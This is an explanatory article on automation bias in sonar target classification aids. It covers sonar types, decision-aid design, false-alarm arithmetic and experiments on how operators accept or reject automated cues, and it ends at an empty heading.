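# Automation bias and operator trust in sonar target classification aids

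## What does a sonar classification aid do, and what counts as trusting it too much?

Sonar, short for sound navigation and ranging, uses sound to find and identify things under water, where light and radio waves do not travel far. Navies use it to look for submarines, ships, torpedoes and mines. A contact is anything sonar detects that might be one of these, but might instead be a whale, a rock or a fishing boat. Classification means deciding which it is. A sonar classification aid is software that marks, labels or scores contacts for a human operator, who decides whether to believe it. Mine hunters call such software automatic target recognition, or ATR.

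Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists have studied it mostly in cockpits and control rooms. It is difficult for sonar crews to deal with because the evidence is faint, they often have to act before they are sure, and in many cases nobody ever learns what the contact was. An operator who believes a wrong label, or ignores a correct one, may let a submarine pass as a trawler or give a captain a reason to attack a trawler.

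### Passive, active and side-scan sonar

Passive sonar emits no sound and uses an array of hydrophones (underwater microphones) to pick up the noise of a vessel's engines, pumps and propeller and of the water flowing along its hull. A computer separates the sound by direction, a step called beamforming, and displays it visually. *Data Processing in Passive Sonar Systems*, a 1993 account of British naval research by Rogoyski and James, describes the main displays. A broadband display shows the total sound energy from each direction. A lofargram splits the sound from one direction into frequencies and stacks each new spectrum on the one before, so a machine humming at a steady pitch appears as a vertical line, called a tonal. A "demon" display (for demodulated noise) shows pulses in the loudness of the broadband noise, such as those made by a turning propeller.

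Active sonar transmits a pulse and receives the echo. The delay gives the target's range, which passive sonar can only infer. The clues to the target's identity also differ from those in passive sonar. *Six Years of Research on Human Factor Problems in ASW* (Mackie, 1964), a summary of US Navy-funded experiments on anti-submarine warfare, lists them as the target's motion, size, reflective structure, depth and aspect (how it lies in the beam). Operators judge motion partly from doppler, the shift in the echo's pitch. With two common sonars of the day, the average operator could recognise doppler reliably only if a submarine was moving along the beam at a minimum of 2.2 to 3.9 knots, depending on the model. Operators often needed thirty or more echoes to form a correct idea of the target.

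Side-scan sonar makes images of the seabed. A towed or self-propelled body sends pulses out sideways and builds the picture strip by strip as it moves. A mine typically appears as a bright highlight with a dark shadow behind it. Searching a still picture is a different job from following a sound that rises and fades over minutes or hours, but many of the controlled experiments on classification aids use seabed images.

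### One contact, from the water to the captain

In TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*, retired US Navy sonarman Aaron Amick describes the routine on a submarine patrolling with passive arrays. A contact begins as a slight rise in noise on one bearing, or as a thin line on the narrowband display, which shows individual frequencies. Detection is the judgement that this is more than background. The crew then assigns a tracker, software that follows the contact's bearing or frequency as it changes. The same vessel may show up on both a hull array and a towed array, and in several beams of each, so the crew must also work out which signals belong together. Rogoyski and James call this association. If the crew gets it wrong, the operator may try to classify two ships as one.

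In Amick's account, an operator classifies a contact in two steps. The operator first forms an impression on hearing it: sea life, earthquake, merchant ship, trawler, warship or submarine. The operator then spends 30 to 45 seconds analyzing the engine, hydraulic pumps and propeller blades, and either confirms the impression or changes it. Matthews, Bos and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators*, describe the analysis as a search for a pattern of base frequencies and harmonics that matches the signature of a known source. The classification may be as broad as "submarine", or it may specify a type such as a diesel-electric submarine, a class and nationality, or one particular boat.

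The sonar supervisor, usually the most experienced member of the team, stands behind the operators, watches all the displays and reports to the officer in charge of the approach, typically the captain. Another team computes the contact's course, speed and range, the solution a weapon would receive before launch. The supervisor works out a separate solution from the raw acoustic data and compares the two. The procedure therefore already includes a human check on the computed solution, but the check is useful only if the supervisor works from the raw data.

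Sonar classification is difficult without an aid. In Mackie's 1964 summary, trained operators typically scored between 50% and 70% on practical tests of fairly difficult active-sonar problems. Guessing between "submarine" and "nonsubmarine" would score 50% on a balanced test. Mackie also found that reporting with the traditional three labels ("probable submarine", "possible submarine", "nonsubmarine") lost a serious amount of the operator's information before it reached the decision-maker. He recommended that aids give an output tied directly to the probability that the target is a submarine divided by the probability that it is not.

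### Aids that cue, aids that name, aids that advise

A cueing aid tells the operator where to look. On the submarines Amick describes, the sonar computer stores a set of threat events, and the display marks any detection that meets the requirements for one. An ATR system that draws a box around a patch of seabed is also a cueing aid. The argument for cueing is the volume of data. Rogoyski and James thought a human operator would be better than an automatic detector at finding vessels without raising false detections, but long arrays produce far more beams than any affordable crew can watch. Operators therefore don't look at part of the sea unless the software alerts them.

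Advising aids go further and propose an action. *Information Management* (Jacobus, Yan and Barrett, 2002) describes a US submarine project, Option Reduction, that took in the positions of surrounding ships, along with the errors in those positions, and highlighted courses and speeds likely to avoid a close approach, keep to schedule and escape detection. Aids that recommend engagement, meaning the use of a weapon or countermeasure against a contact, are also of this kind, but the stakes are much higher and the operator has less of the task left to do.

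Aids that name the contact fall between these two. Rogoyski and James describe one, SoCS, whose rules came from long interviews with expert sonar analysts and whose interface let an operator inspect every rule behind a conclusion. They wrote in 1993 that no fully automatic classifier outperformed a human expert. That claim is now dated, and many later classifiers learn from recordings instead of following written rules. But the fullest public description of how such an aid divides the work with its user also dates from the 1990s.

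### The Horizon decision aid

*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes in detail Horizon, an Australian prototype for submarine sonar teams. Horizon combined findings that people or other systems had already made, rather than processing sound itself. Its inputs were bearings, individual tones, sets of harmonics, transients (short sounds such as a clang), emissions from the target's own sonar, an operator's judgement by ear, periscope sightings, radar, intercepted radio emissions, and intelligence about which vessels to expect in the area.

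Most of these findings are imprecise, and they concern different attributes. One source may suggest a nationality while another gives the number of diesel engines. Horizon held sixteen lists of attributes and the links between them. It linked the Oberon class, for example, to Australia and Canada, two diesels, one shaft and a speed of 17 knots, so evidence of two diesels was also evidence about class. Horizon could also assign belief from a source to a group of possibilities ("some diesel submarine") without dividing it among the members. Mansell chose this method, evidential reasoning, because it handled mixed levels of detail naturally, but acknowledged that ordinary probability theory could also represent the uncertainty.

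Before combining sources, Horizon could discount each one according to the user's rating. By default, a rating of "certain", "probable" or "possible" removed 0%, 20% or 40% of the source's belief and left that share uncommitted. These ratings can change which classification gets the most belief. Suppose, as an invented example, that one source assigns all its belief to "submarine", and another assigns 0.9 to "fishing vessel" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine them, multiplies the beliefs together, discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest. With no discount, the result is complete belief in "submarine", because the first source left no belief for anything else. If the user rates both sources "probable", "submarine" gets about 0.53 and "fishing vessel" 0.34. If the user rates the first source "probable" and the second "certain", "fishing vessel"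 gets 0.64 and "submarine" 0.29.

Horizon also offered more cautious ways of combining evidence, and Mansell was evaluating a rule that moves contradictory belief to an "unknown" option. In the case with two "probable" sources, "unknown" would receive about 0.58. Users could learn to read a high "unknown" value as a warning that the sources conflict, that the database lacks the target's signature, or that the target is disguising itself.

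The sonar supervisor and the operators chose which findings to include, divided their belief among the possibilities when entering a report by hand, rated the sources, and judged whether two reports were independent or came from the same origin. They also decided how specific a classification to send to command. The program highlighted the finding that had most influenced the result, so that a doubtful user could remove it and calculate again. Mansell remarks from experience that uniformed personnel tend to overestimate when they put numbers on their beliefs, and discounting was partly meant to correct this. When discounting left a result inconclusive, the suggested remedy was to run the calculation again without it. That seems a risky habit to teach, because it produces a firmer answer from the same evidence.

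Mansell tried Horizon on a limited set of synthetic data and reports no trial with operators. Mansell's account is good evidence of what designers expected a supervisor to do, but it doesn't show what supervisors would have done on a busy watch.

### Misuse, disuse and the match between trust and reliability

Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly have to infer it from questionnaires or behaviour. One such behaviour is compliance, which means acting as the aid says when it raises an alert, as when an operator turns to a bearing because the display has flagged it. Another is reliance on silence, which many papers simply call "reliance". It means assuming that nothing is there because the aid has raised no alert, as when an operator leaves a whole sector unexamined because the automatic detector shows nothing in it. Both are often sensible, and a crew with more beams than people to watch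 them has little choice but to rely on silence.

Over-reliance, or misuse, is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, as when the aid labels a submarine as a merchant ship and the operator reports a merchant ship. Disuse is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, as when an operator skips over a mine the aid has marked because it has marked too many rocks as mines. Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the aid's reliability in the case at hand. A supervisor has well-calibrated trust if they believe the aid about merchant ships in quiet deep water, where it is usually right, and doubt it in a noisy strait, where it often fails. Believing it equally in both places would be poor calibration, even if that level of trust roughly matched the aid's average reliability.

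Automation bias is easy to confuse with over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output from the aid. Suppose an aid labels a contact a trawler, and the operator reports a trawler without opening the narrowband display, which shows a tonal that no trawler makes. Skipping that check is automation bias, and accepting the label is also over-reliance because the label was wrong. If the contact had been a trawler, skipping the check would still have been automation bias, but not over-reliance. An operator who examines all the evidence and is misled by a poor signal has accepted a wrong output without automation bias. Researchers therefore need to know what the contact was to count over-reliance, but to identify automation bias they need to know what evidence the operator looked at and how much weight the operator gave it.

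Accepting a wrong classification does not always show that the operator trusts the aid too much. Suppose an operator working alone is right 65% of the time, the aid is right 80% of the time, and the operator cannot tell which of the aid's calls are wrong. The operator does better by always following the aid, even though this means accepting its errors on one contact in five. Trust is excessive when the operator did not use evidence that was available in a reasonable time and would have separated some of the wrong calls from the correct ones.

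Using that evidence may be difficult. Mackie (1974), in *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals*, reports an experiment in which experienced sonar personnel listened to recorded contacts and named the clues they heard. The experimenters gave a true suggestion about the target's identity for half of the signals and a false but plausible one for the other half. The suggestions changed which clues the listeners reported. The experiment involved no software, and the summary doesn't give the size of the effect. But an aid's label is also a suggestion about identity, so an operator who reads it before listening may hear the clues it implies and still sincerely report having checked.

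Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. People show automation bias when they act on a decision aid's wrong advice, or miss an event because the aid gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because in both cases the operator's attention has moved away from the raw information. This can happen even while the operator is looking straight at it. Both novices and experts were prone to these errors, and simple practice did not cure complacency. The review's evidence comes largely from simulated flying and process control, but it is consistent with Mackie's 1964 finding that sonar watchkeepers could miss signals even with their eyes fixed on the display.

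### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well an operator or an aid separates targets from everything else. For a mine-hunting aid, there are four possible outcomes.

| | A mine is present | No mine is present |
|---|---|---|
| The aid marks the spot | Hit | False alarm |
| The aid stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real mines that the aid marks, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-mines that it marks. Both rates depend on the aid's sensitivity, which is how well it tells mines from non-mines, and on its decision threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before marking something. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

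The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (read "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that the evidence from targets and from non-targets follows two normal curves of equal width, and d' is the distance between their peaks. An aid that marks 93% of mines and 30% of non-mines has a d' of 1.48 + 0.52, or 2.0. One that marks 70% of mines and 7% of non-mines has a d' of 0.52 + 1.48, also 2.0. The two aids discriminate equally well and differ only in threshold, but they would seem very different to an operator on watch. A d' of zero means performance no better than guessing. If the operators in Mackie's 1964 tests had erred at the same rate on targets and non-targets, their range of 50% to 70% correct would correspond to a d' between zero and about 1.

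Mackie found that operators also have thresholds, in the form of personal standards for what counts as a target, and that the strictness of these standards substantially affected both detections and false alarms. The experiments in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* inserted artificial targets into the display and gave watchkeepers feedback on their performance. Their threshold for reporting dropped and their detection efficiency rose, with a modest increase in false alarms, and a further experiment with trained sonar operators confirmed the benefits. Similarly, if operators find more mines with a classification aid, they may be discriminating better or only saying "mine" more often, and the hit rate alone cannot show which.

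### What the public record can and cannot show

There is little direct public evidence on how operators use passive acoustic aids, because navies keep the performance of the sonar they field classified. Mackie's programme tested serving submarine sonarmen, but the reports on three of its experiments were Confidential or Secret, and the 1974 summary gives the direction of most effects without the numbers. Jacobus and colleagues describe the US Navy testing its submarine algorithms on exercise recordings supplied by the Office of Naval Intelligence. Even an experiment on seabed scans, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, does not describe its target objects, for security reasons.

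The evidence has to come from other kinds of study. Much of the experimental work uses seabed images with artificial mines in them. For *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the researchers recruited 70 adults from the Dalhousie University community, whose average age was 20 and who received psychology course credit and a small payment. The researchers in the fatigue study used seabed data from practice missions and consulted specialists in the task, so their materials are closer to the job. Simulators of passive sonar are rarer. *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties* describes one for novices, who watch for signals of varying strength and sort them into categories. Matthews and colleagues used modelling to study tools for sonar operators. In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*,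 Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth propose a game for studying trust between sonar operators and AI, which suggests that work on passive sonar is still at an early stage.

These studies can show how people weigh an alert against their own judgement, and that probably carries over to other displays to some extent. The error rates are less likely to carry over, because a side-scan image holds still and shows the whole object at once, whereas a vessel's acoustic signature changes with its speed, its aspect and the path the sound has taken. Jacobus and colleagues found synthetic data a poor guide to how sonar algorithms would perform in the fleet. They were testing software, but an operator's accuracy on artificial targets deserves the same caution.

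## Why are most alerts false, and how do operators respond?

An aid with a modest false alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert if few contacts are real targets. An operator looking at an alert needs to know the probability that a target is really there, called the positive predictive value. This depends on how well the aid works and on prevalence, the share of contacts that are real targets, which designers don't control.

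### Working out how many alerts are true

Let p be the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Out of N contacts, pN are targets, and the aid marks a fraction H of them, which gives pHN true alerts. The other (1 − p)N contacts are not targets, and the aid marks a fraction F of those, which gives (1 − p)FN false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

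PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a mine-hunting aid has two threshold settings. At the strict setting it marks 78% of mines and 12% of other objects. At the loose setting it marks 90% of mines and 24% of other objects. Its sensitivity is nearly the same at both (d' of about 2).

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| PPV when half of all contacts are mines | 87% | 79% |
| PPV when one contact in 1,000 is a mine | 0.65% | 0.37% |
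| Mines marked, out of 100 among 100,000 contacts | 78 | 90 |
| False alerts among the same 100,000 contacts | 11,988 | 23,976 |

When mines are rare, the operator has to examine about 155 alerts for each mine found at the strict setting, and about 267 at the loose one. This is because an alert only multiplies the odds that a contact is a mine by H/F, which is 6.5 at the strict setting. If the odds were even before the alert, they rise to 6.5 to 1, or a probability of 87%. If they were 1 to 999, they rise to 6.5 to 999, and the contact is still almost certainly not a mine.

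Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At this prevalence, an aid with a d' of 2 would mark only about 1.5% of the mines if its threshold were high enough for half its alerts to be true. But only about one unmarked contact in 4,000 is a mine at the strict setting, and about one in 7,600 at the loose setting. Operators who learned the truth about every contact would soon come to doubt the alerts and trust the aid when it left a contact unmarked, and they would nearly always be right.

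One in 1,000 is only an illustration, but false contacts were the normal case for the destroyer crews that Wylie and Mackie (1972) studied for the US Navy in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*. They pointed out that most false contacts at sea come from objects that resemble a submarine and return a real echo on every ping, rather than from random noise. Noise almost never marks the same place on the display over several pings, so waiting for more pings helps the operator rule it out, but the false contacts from real objects stay on the screen. They thought newer sonars had made this worse by giving up detail in the echo for longer range.

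Public figures on alerts in daily use are available from air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that generated 315 such alerts in eleven months, of which expert reviewers judged 313 false. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities that handle aircraft en route. They based the estimate partly on how long the alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so some of these alerts may have been correct but not useful.

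### Why designers accept more false alarms

In the example with 100 mines, moving from the strict to the loose setting finds 12 more mines and adds 11,988 false alerts, or 999 for each extra mine. The loose setting is the better choice if missing a mine is more than 999 times as bad as checking a false alert. If each check takes one minute, an operator spends about 17 hours on false alerts for each extra mine found, which is worthwhile if the mine would otherwise sink a ship.

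Mine-hunting aids typically use a low threshold for this reason, according to Shala Knocton and colleagues in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, though the settings of systems in service are not public. Anti-submarine crews face a harder decision because a false contact can do much more harm than a minute's delay. Wylie and Mackie mention wasted fuel and weapons, and a ship leaving its place in the defensive screen around other vessels.

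The calculation also holds only if someone checks every alert. At one minute each, this would take about 400 hours at the loose setting and 200 at the strict setting. A crew with only 200 hours can check nearly every alert at the strict setting and find about 78 mines. At the loose setting it can check only half the alerts, and will find about 45 mines if it can't tell which alerts are more likely to be mines. Even with unlimited time, an operator who checks every alert at the strict setting will find fewer mines at the loose setting if the extra false alarms lead them to check less than 87% of the alerts there.

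Hartman and Turriff (2002) recall in *Undersea Warfare Systems Engineering and Assessment* that in the 1980s the rate of false alerts was one of the main limits on where and how well the US Navy could use low-frequency active sonar. This problem led the navy's engineers to work on better classification algorithms.

### The cry wolf effect in mine hunting

The cry wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alerts, or to ignore them, after too many false ones. This causes harm when the operator ignores a true alert. Responding less to some alerts is reasonable, since an alert with a 0.37% chance of being true deserves less urgency than one with a 79% chance. Operators make a mistake when they dismiss alerts that a quick look at the image would have confirmed.

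Knocton and colleagues tested the strict and loose settings described above on their 70 students. They put synthetic mines into sonar images of the seabed by measuring the noise in each image, adding similar noise to an ideal picture of a mine, and inserting the result. The students either clicked where they saw a mine or clicked a box marked "no mine". When the aid was on, it drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

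After a training block with feedback, each student completed two blocks of 50 images without the aid and two blocks of 100 with it, one at each setting. Half the images in every block contained a mine. The researchers varied the order of the two settings between students and gave no feedback after training. The aid was correct on 83% of images at both settings, with a reported d' of 2.00. At the strict setting it made 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines per hundred images, and at the loose setting it made 12 false alarms and missed 5.

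Before each aided block, half the students were told to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials, and that the system might detect more or fewer mines as a result. Those percentages were shares of the images without mines. The shares of all trials were 12% and 6%, so a student who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid produced.

The uninformed students became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, which is the opposite of the cry wolf effect. Their average response bias was 1.12 at the strict setting and 1.01 at the loose setting (a lower number means a greater readiness to say "mine"). The informed students barely changed, with averages of 1.12 and 1.09. Knocton and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain the shift in the uninformed group, since the actual share of mines had not changed.

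The informed students trusted the aid more than the uninformed students did, but neither group's trust differed significantly between the two settings. Knowing the rate did not improve the students' ability to tell mines from other objects. Sensitivity and self-confidence were lower with the aid at the loose setting than in the later block without it. At the strict setting, sensitivity was about the same as without the aid.

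The students clearly gained little or nothing from the aid. They were right on 70% of images in the first unaided block and 84% in the later one, compared with 81% with the aid at the strict setting and 82% at the loose setting. The aid alone was right 83% of the time, so students using it did no better than the aid alone or than they did in the later unaided block. If the errors of student and aid were unrelated, a person of the same ability who weighed each cue correctly would have reached about 90% at both settings. That figure would be lower if student and aid made errors on the same difficult images. Practice also complicates the comparison, because the students were still learning during the first block.

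The experiment is a weak test of the cry wolf effect. With mines in half the images, 79% to 87% of the alerts were true, so the students had good reason to keep taking them seriously. If only one contact in 1,000 had been a mine, they could have worked through every image without seeing a mine. The lack of feedback was more realistic, because crews at sea seldom learn what a contact was. But Knocton and colleagues expect experienced operators to recognise the aid's errors faster than novices, who may mistake a false alarm for a hit.

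### When nobody confirms the alert

In 2023, researchers at Dalhousie reported a similar mine-detection task in which 50 students had two advisers, an automated aid and a human "co-commander". The co-commander was supposedly another participant but was really a colleague of the researchers, and the computer generated this person's advice. For each of 340 images, the students recorded a first impression, saw both recommendations, and gave a final answer.

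The aid was right about 70% of the time for both groups. For one group it made false alarms on 25% of trials and misses on 5.6%, and the researchers reversed these rates for the other group. The co-commander was right 73% of the time for both groups and made as many false alarms as misses. The students rated their trust in both advisers and their confidence in themselves before the task and after each of its three blocks.

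Students' trust in the aid declined over the session, but the aid's false alarm rate did not significantly affect that trust. The rate did affect trust in the human adviser, which was higher among students whose aid made few false alarms and many misses. These students also became more confident in themselves during the task, while the others did not.

The researchers' explanation is that a false alarm may pass for a hit if nobody confirms what was there. A student who sees a rectangle around a mine-like rock and never learns that it is a rock may conclude that the aid has found a mine. Misses were probably easier to notice, or at least suspect. When the co-commander pointed to something the aid had not marked, the co-commander seemed to have done better than the aid. When students thought they had found such an object themselves, they may have credited their own skill. The researchers had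 also described the aid as matching objects against known features of mines, which may have made its mistakes seem excusable.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, as it could have by giving feedback to only some of the students. The effect on trust in the co-commander was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the gap between the groups did not clearly grow as the students gained experience. The published results cover trust and confidence, so they do not show whether the students followed the aid's advice any less.

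If the explanation is right, operators may keep trusting an aid whose alerts are nearly all false, because the cry wolf effect appears only when they learn, or at least believe, that the alerts were false. A mine-hunting crew may find out when a diver or a vehicle inspects the object. A submarine crew that loses a faint contact often cannot check, and its trust may depend on how convincing the alerts looked.

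### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Misses should cause a different problem from false alarms. When an aid often misses targets, operators cannot safely assume that its silence means nothing is there, so they have to keep watching the raw data. In *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens set out a model in which false alarms reduce compliance, meaning how readily people act on alerts, and misses reduce reliance on silence. This division makes sense for a rational user, since false alarms are no reason to distrust the aid's silence and misses are no reason to distrust its alerts.

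Their evidence, from people flying a simulated drone, did not completely separate the two effects. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reported a better test. In it, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also reporting when a gauge moved out of its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had a spoken alert that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether their response was correct.

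Over 80 trials, the aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 gauge failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The aid prone to misses raised no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Since the first aid never missed a failure, its users had no need to look at the gauge until it gave an alert. If false alarms affected only compliance, then before any alert these students should have controlled the joystick as well as students with the perfect aid. They did much worse, which Dixon and colleagues took as evidence that the students were checking the gauge anyway. False alarms also hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. Sensitivity was 2.04 with the aid prone to false alarms, 2.61 with the aid prone to misses, and 3.03 with no aid.

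Another measure from the same experiment fits the original division better. When the aid was correctly silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as the 93% for the perfect aid. With the miss-prone aid, agreement was 82%. So when the aid was silent, false alarms hardly changed the students' final answers, but they did change where the students looked. The students may have been expecting an alert rather than distrusting the silence. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first twelve seconds, so a student might sensibly have started checking the gauge early.

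In a more recent experiment, false alarms and misses had different effects on behaviour but lowered trust by a similar amount. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants an aid for avoiding collisions between simulated drones, and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. People complied less with the alerts of an aid prone to false alarms, and relied less on an aid prone to misses when it gave no alert.

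Yusuke Yamani, a member of the same team, gives more detail in slides for the talk *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025). The imperfect aids were right 70% of the time, and the team measured reliance as agreement with the aid when it gave no signal. Changes in trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance. A trust questionnaire may therefore help predict whether an operator will act on an alert, but be much less useful for predicting whether the operator will search an area where the aid has marked nothing.

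The 2006 and 2026 results both show separate effects when the measure is agreement with the aid, so they conflict less than they seem to. The overlap in Dixon's experiment appears when the measure is performance on another task. Sonar operators usually have other tasks, so a crew whose aid raises many false alarms might still report nothing in the quiet sectors but track its existing contacts less well. This extrapolates from experiments with gauges and simulated drones, and neither experiment used targets as rare as submarines.

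Experienced professionals do not always show the cry wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from working control centres. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more true alerts ignored or answered late, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often started to respond before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves. But they had advantages that sonar crews lack. More than half of their alerts were true, and a radar display shows the positions of both aircraft much more clearly than a sonar display shows the identity of a faint contact.

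### What false contacts cost the person who reports them

The experiments so far treat the operator as working alone, but a sonar operator reports to a supervisor and a captain who may not welcome another false contact. Wylie and Mackie studied this in the early 1970s, before the classification aids discussed here. They visited destroyers in four US ports and asked 99 officers and 119 sonar operators to rank 17 situations, ranging from routine steaming at night to escorting a wartime convoy. Each person ranked them five times, by how sure sonar operators should be before reporting, how likely they were to meet a submarine, and how serious the consequences would be of a missed contact, a false contact, and a delayed report.

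The respondents largely agreed on everything except false contacts. About 55% ranked false contacts as most harmful in the wartime situations, 28% ranked them as least harmful there, and 17% followed no consistent pattern. Rank, fleet and experience did not predict which view a respondent held. An operator and a captain could therefore agree that missing a submarine would be disastrous but hold opposite views on how harmful a false alarm would be.

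People who thought false contacts did the least harm in wartime also wanted a larger drop in the reporting threshold between peace and war. In a later detection experiment with ten experienced operators, those who considered wartime false contacts more harmful made fewer false reports, with a correlation of −0.92. Wylie and Mackie did not consider this conclusive, because the group was small and one man had a large influence on the result.

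In peacetime, sonar crews often responded to false contacts by reporting nothing. A chief sonar technician told the researchers that crews returning from a cruise commonly received an unofficial instruction to have "no contacts". Another recalled being told to "turn your gain down, and it will go away". One commanding officer, however, thought that having too few contacts was a bigger problem than false ones, and that crews should investigate more of the doubtful ones. But an operator who expects a report to annoy the bridge has a reason to keep quiet even when the evidence is fairly good.

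In the detection experiment, 18 sonarmen looked for simulated submarine echoes on photographs of a real sonar display. Each man watched 72 sequences of six pings over about three hours, and 48 of the sequences contained a target. In the first week, civilian researchers ran the session as an ordinary experiment. In the second week, the men saw the same images, but a Navy commander in uniform told them that the first session had been a warm-up and that they were now looking at recent data that mattered for tactics against Soviet submarines. The answer booklets carried security markings.

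Performance improved on both types of sonar pulse when the men had the commander's attention. For the frequency-modulated pulse, false reports fell by 50% and correct reports by only 4%. For the constant-frequency pulse, false reports fell by 31% and correct reports rose by 20%. The researchers estimated that d' rose from 1.09 to 1.47 for the first pulse and from 0.69 to 1.13 for the second. These estimates depend on a rough assumption about how many chances the men had to make a false report. The finding that discrimination improved for the constant-frequency pulse doesn't depend on that assumption, because more correct reports and fewer false ones mean better discrimination under any reasonable model.

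All the men did the low-attention session first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Wylie and Mackie thought practice had little effect, since most of the men knew the display well and nobody received feedback. The experiment used real sonar operators and an acoustic display, so it is closer to the job than most evidence on trust in aids. But it had no automated aid, so it cannot show whether a captain's interest would make operators check an aid's alerts more carefully. It suggests that poor discrimination on a quiet watch may come partly from superiors' lack of interest, not only from the sonar or the operator's ability.

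The men also rated each contact they reported as "good", "fair" or "marginal". In the first session, 74% of their "good" reports on the frequency-modulated pulse were correct, compared with 58% of the "fair" ones and 48% of the "marginal" ones. All three figures would be much lower at sea, because two thirds of the sequences in the experiment contained a target. Officers could still have used the ratings to decide which contacts to investigate first. In the survey, 83% of respondents said that knowing how sure the sonar operators were would be very useful to the bridge in wartime, and 68% said that the bridge could judge this poorly or not at all.

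Wylie and Mackie were most worried about the first weeks of a war. They expected operators to start reporting far more contacts, most of them false, to officers who had little practice handling them. If those officers showed their dissatisfaction, operators might start withholding contacts again, at a time when some of the contacts would be submarines.

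## Do operators accept wrong cues and reject right ones?

In the public experiment closest to real mine hunting, trained naval personnel accepted wrong cues and rejected right ones at similar rates. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Max Smith and colleagues at the US Naval Health Research Center recruited 41 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar scans for threats on the seabed. Participants had to stay awake for more than 24 hours. The researchers excluded five because they could not confirm that they had done so, and analysed the results of the other 36.

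### Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Each search used a long sonar scan from a practice mission, to which the researchers had added ten artificial targets. Five were the type the operator had orders to find, and five were two other types. The operator scrolled through the scan, drew a box around anything suspicious, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When the aid was on, it drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as the main target type, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The researchers modelled its error rates on those of systems in service and kept them secret, even from the operators.

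The searches began at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next day. Every operator did one of the two daytime searches with the aid and the other without it. Everyone had the aid for the last two.

The researchers calculated misuse and disuse from the cues each operator saw:

misuse = false cues accepted / false cues seen

disuse = 1 − (correct cues accepted / correct cues seen)

An operator who accepts three of ten false cues has a misuse score of 30%, and one who rejects one of four correct cues has a disuse score of 25%. The averages for the aided searches were:

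| | Daytime (alert) | 00:30 | 07:00 next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Disuse | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| How well confidence separated hits from false alarms (0.5 = not at all) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

An operator who accepted every cue would have scored 100% for misuse and 0% for disuse. The alert operators accepted 78% of correct cues and 27% of false ones. If these acceptances count as hits and false alarms, the averages give a d' of about 1.4 and a nearly neutral threshold. In the later searches, d' is about 1.7 and 1.6. So the operators judged the cues individually, with moderate success, and had no strong tendency to accept or reject them.

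Disuse varied widely among operators, with a standard deviation of 19 to 26 percentage points. This was partly because each scan held only five main targets, so rejecting a single correct cue raised an operator's disuse score by at least 20 points. On average, operators rejected about one correctly cued target per search.

Neither score separates automation bias from operators' own misjudgement. The unaided searches used the same scans without the circles, so comparing how often unaided operators marked the same harmless objects would have shown how many wrong acceptances the cue caused. The researchers do not report this comparison. The misuse score also leaves out targets that both the aid and the operator missed, so it does not measure how often operators wrongly took the absence of a circle to mean that no target was there.

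### Why the aid made little difference

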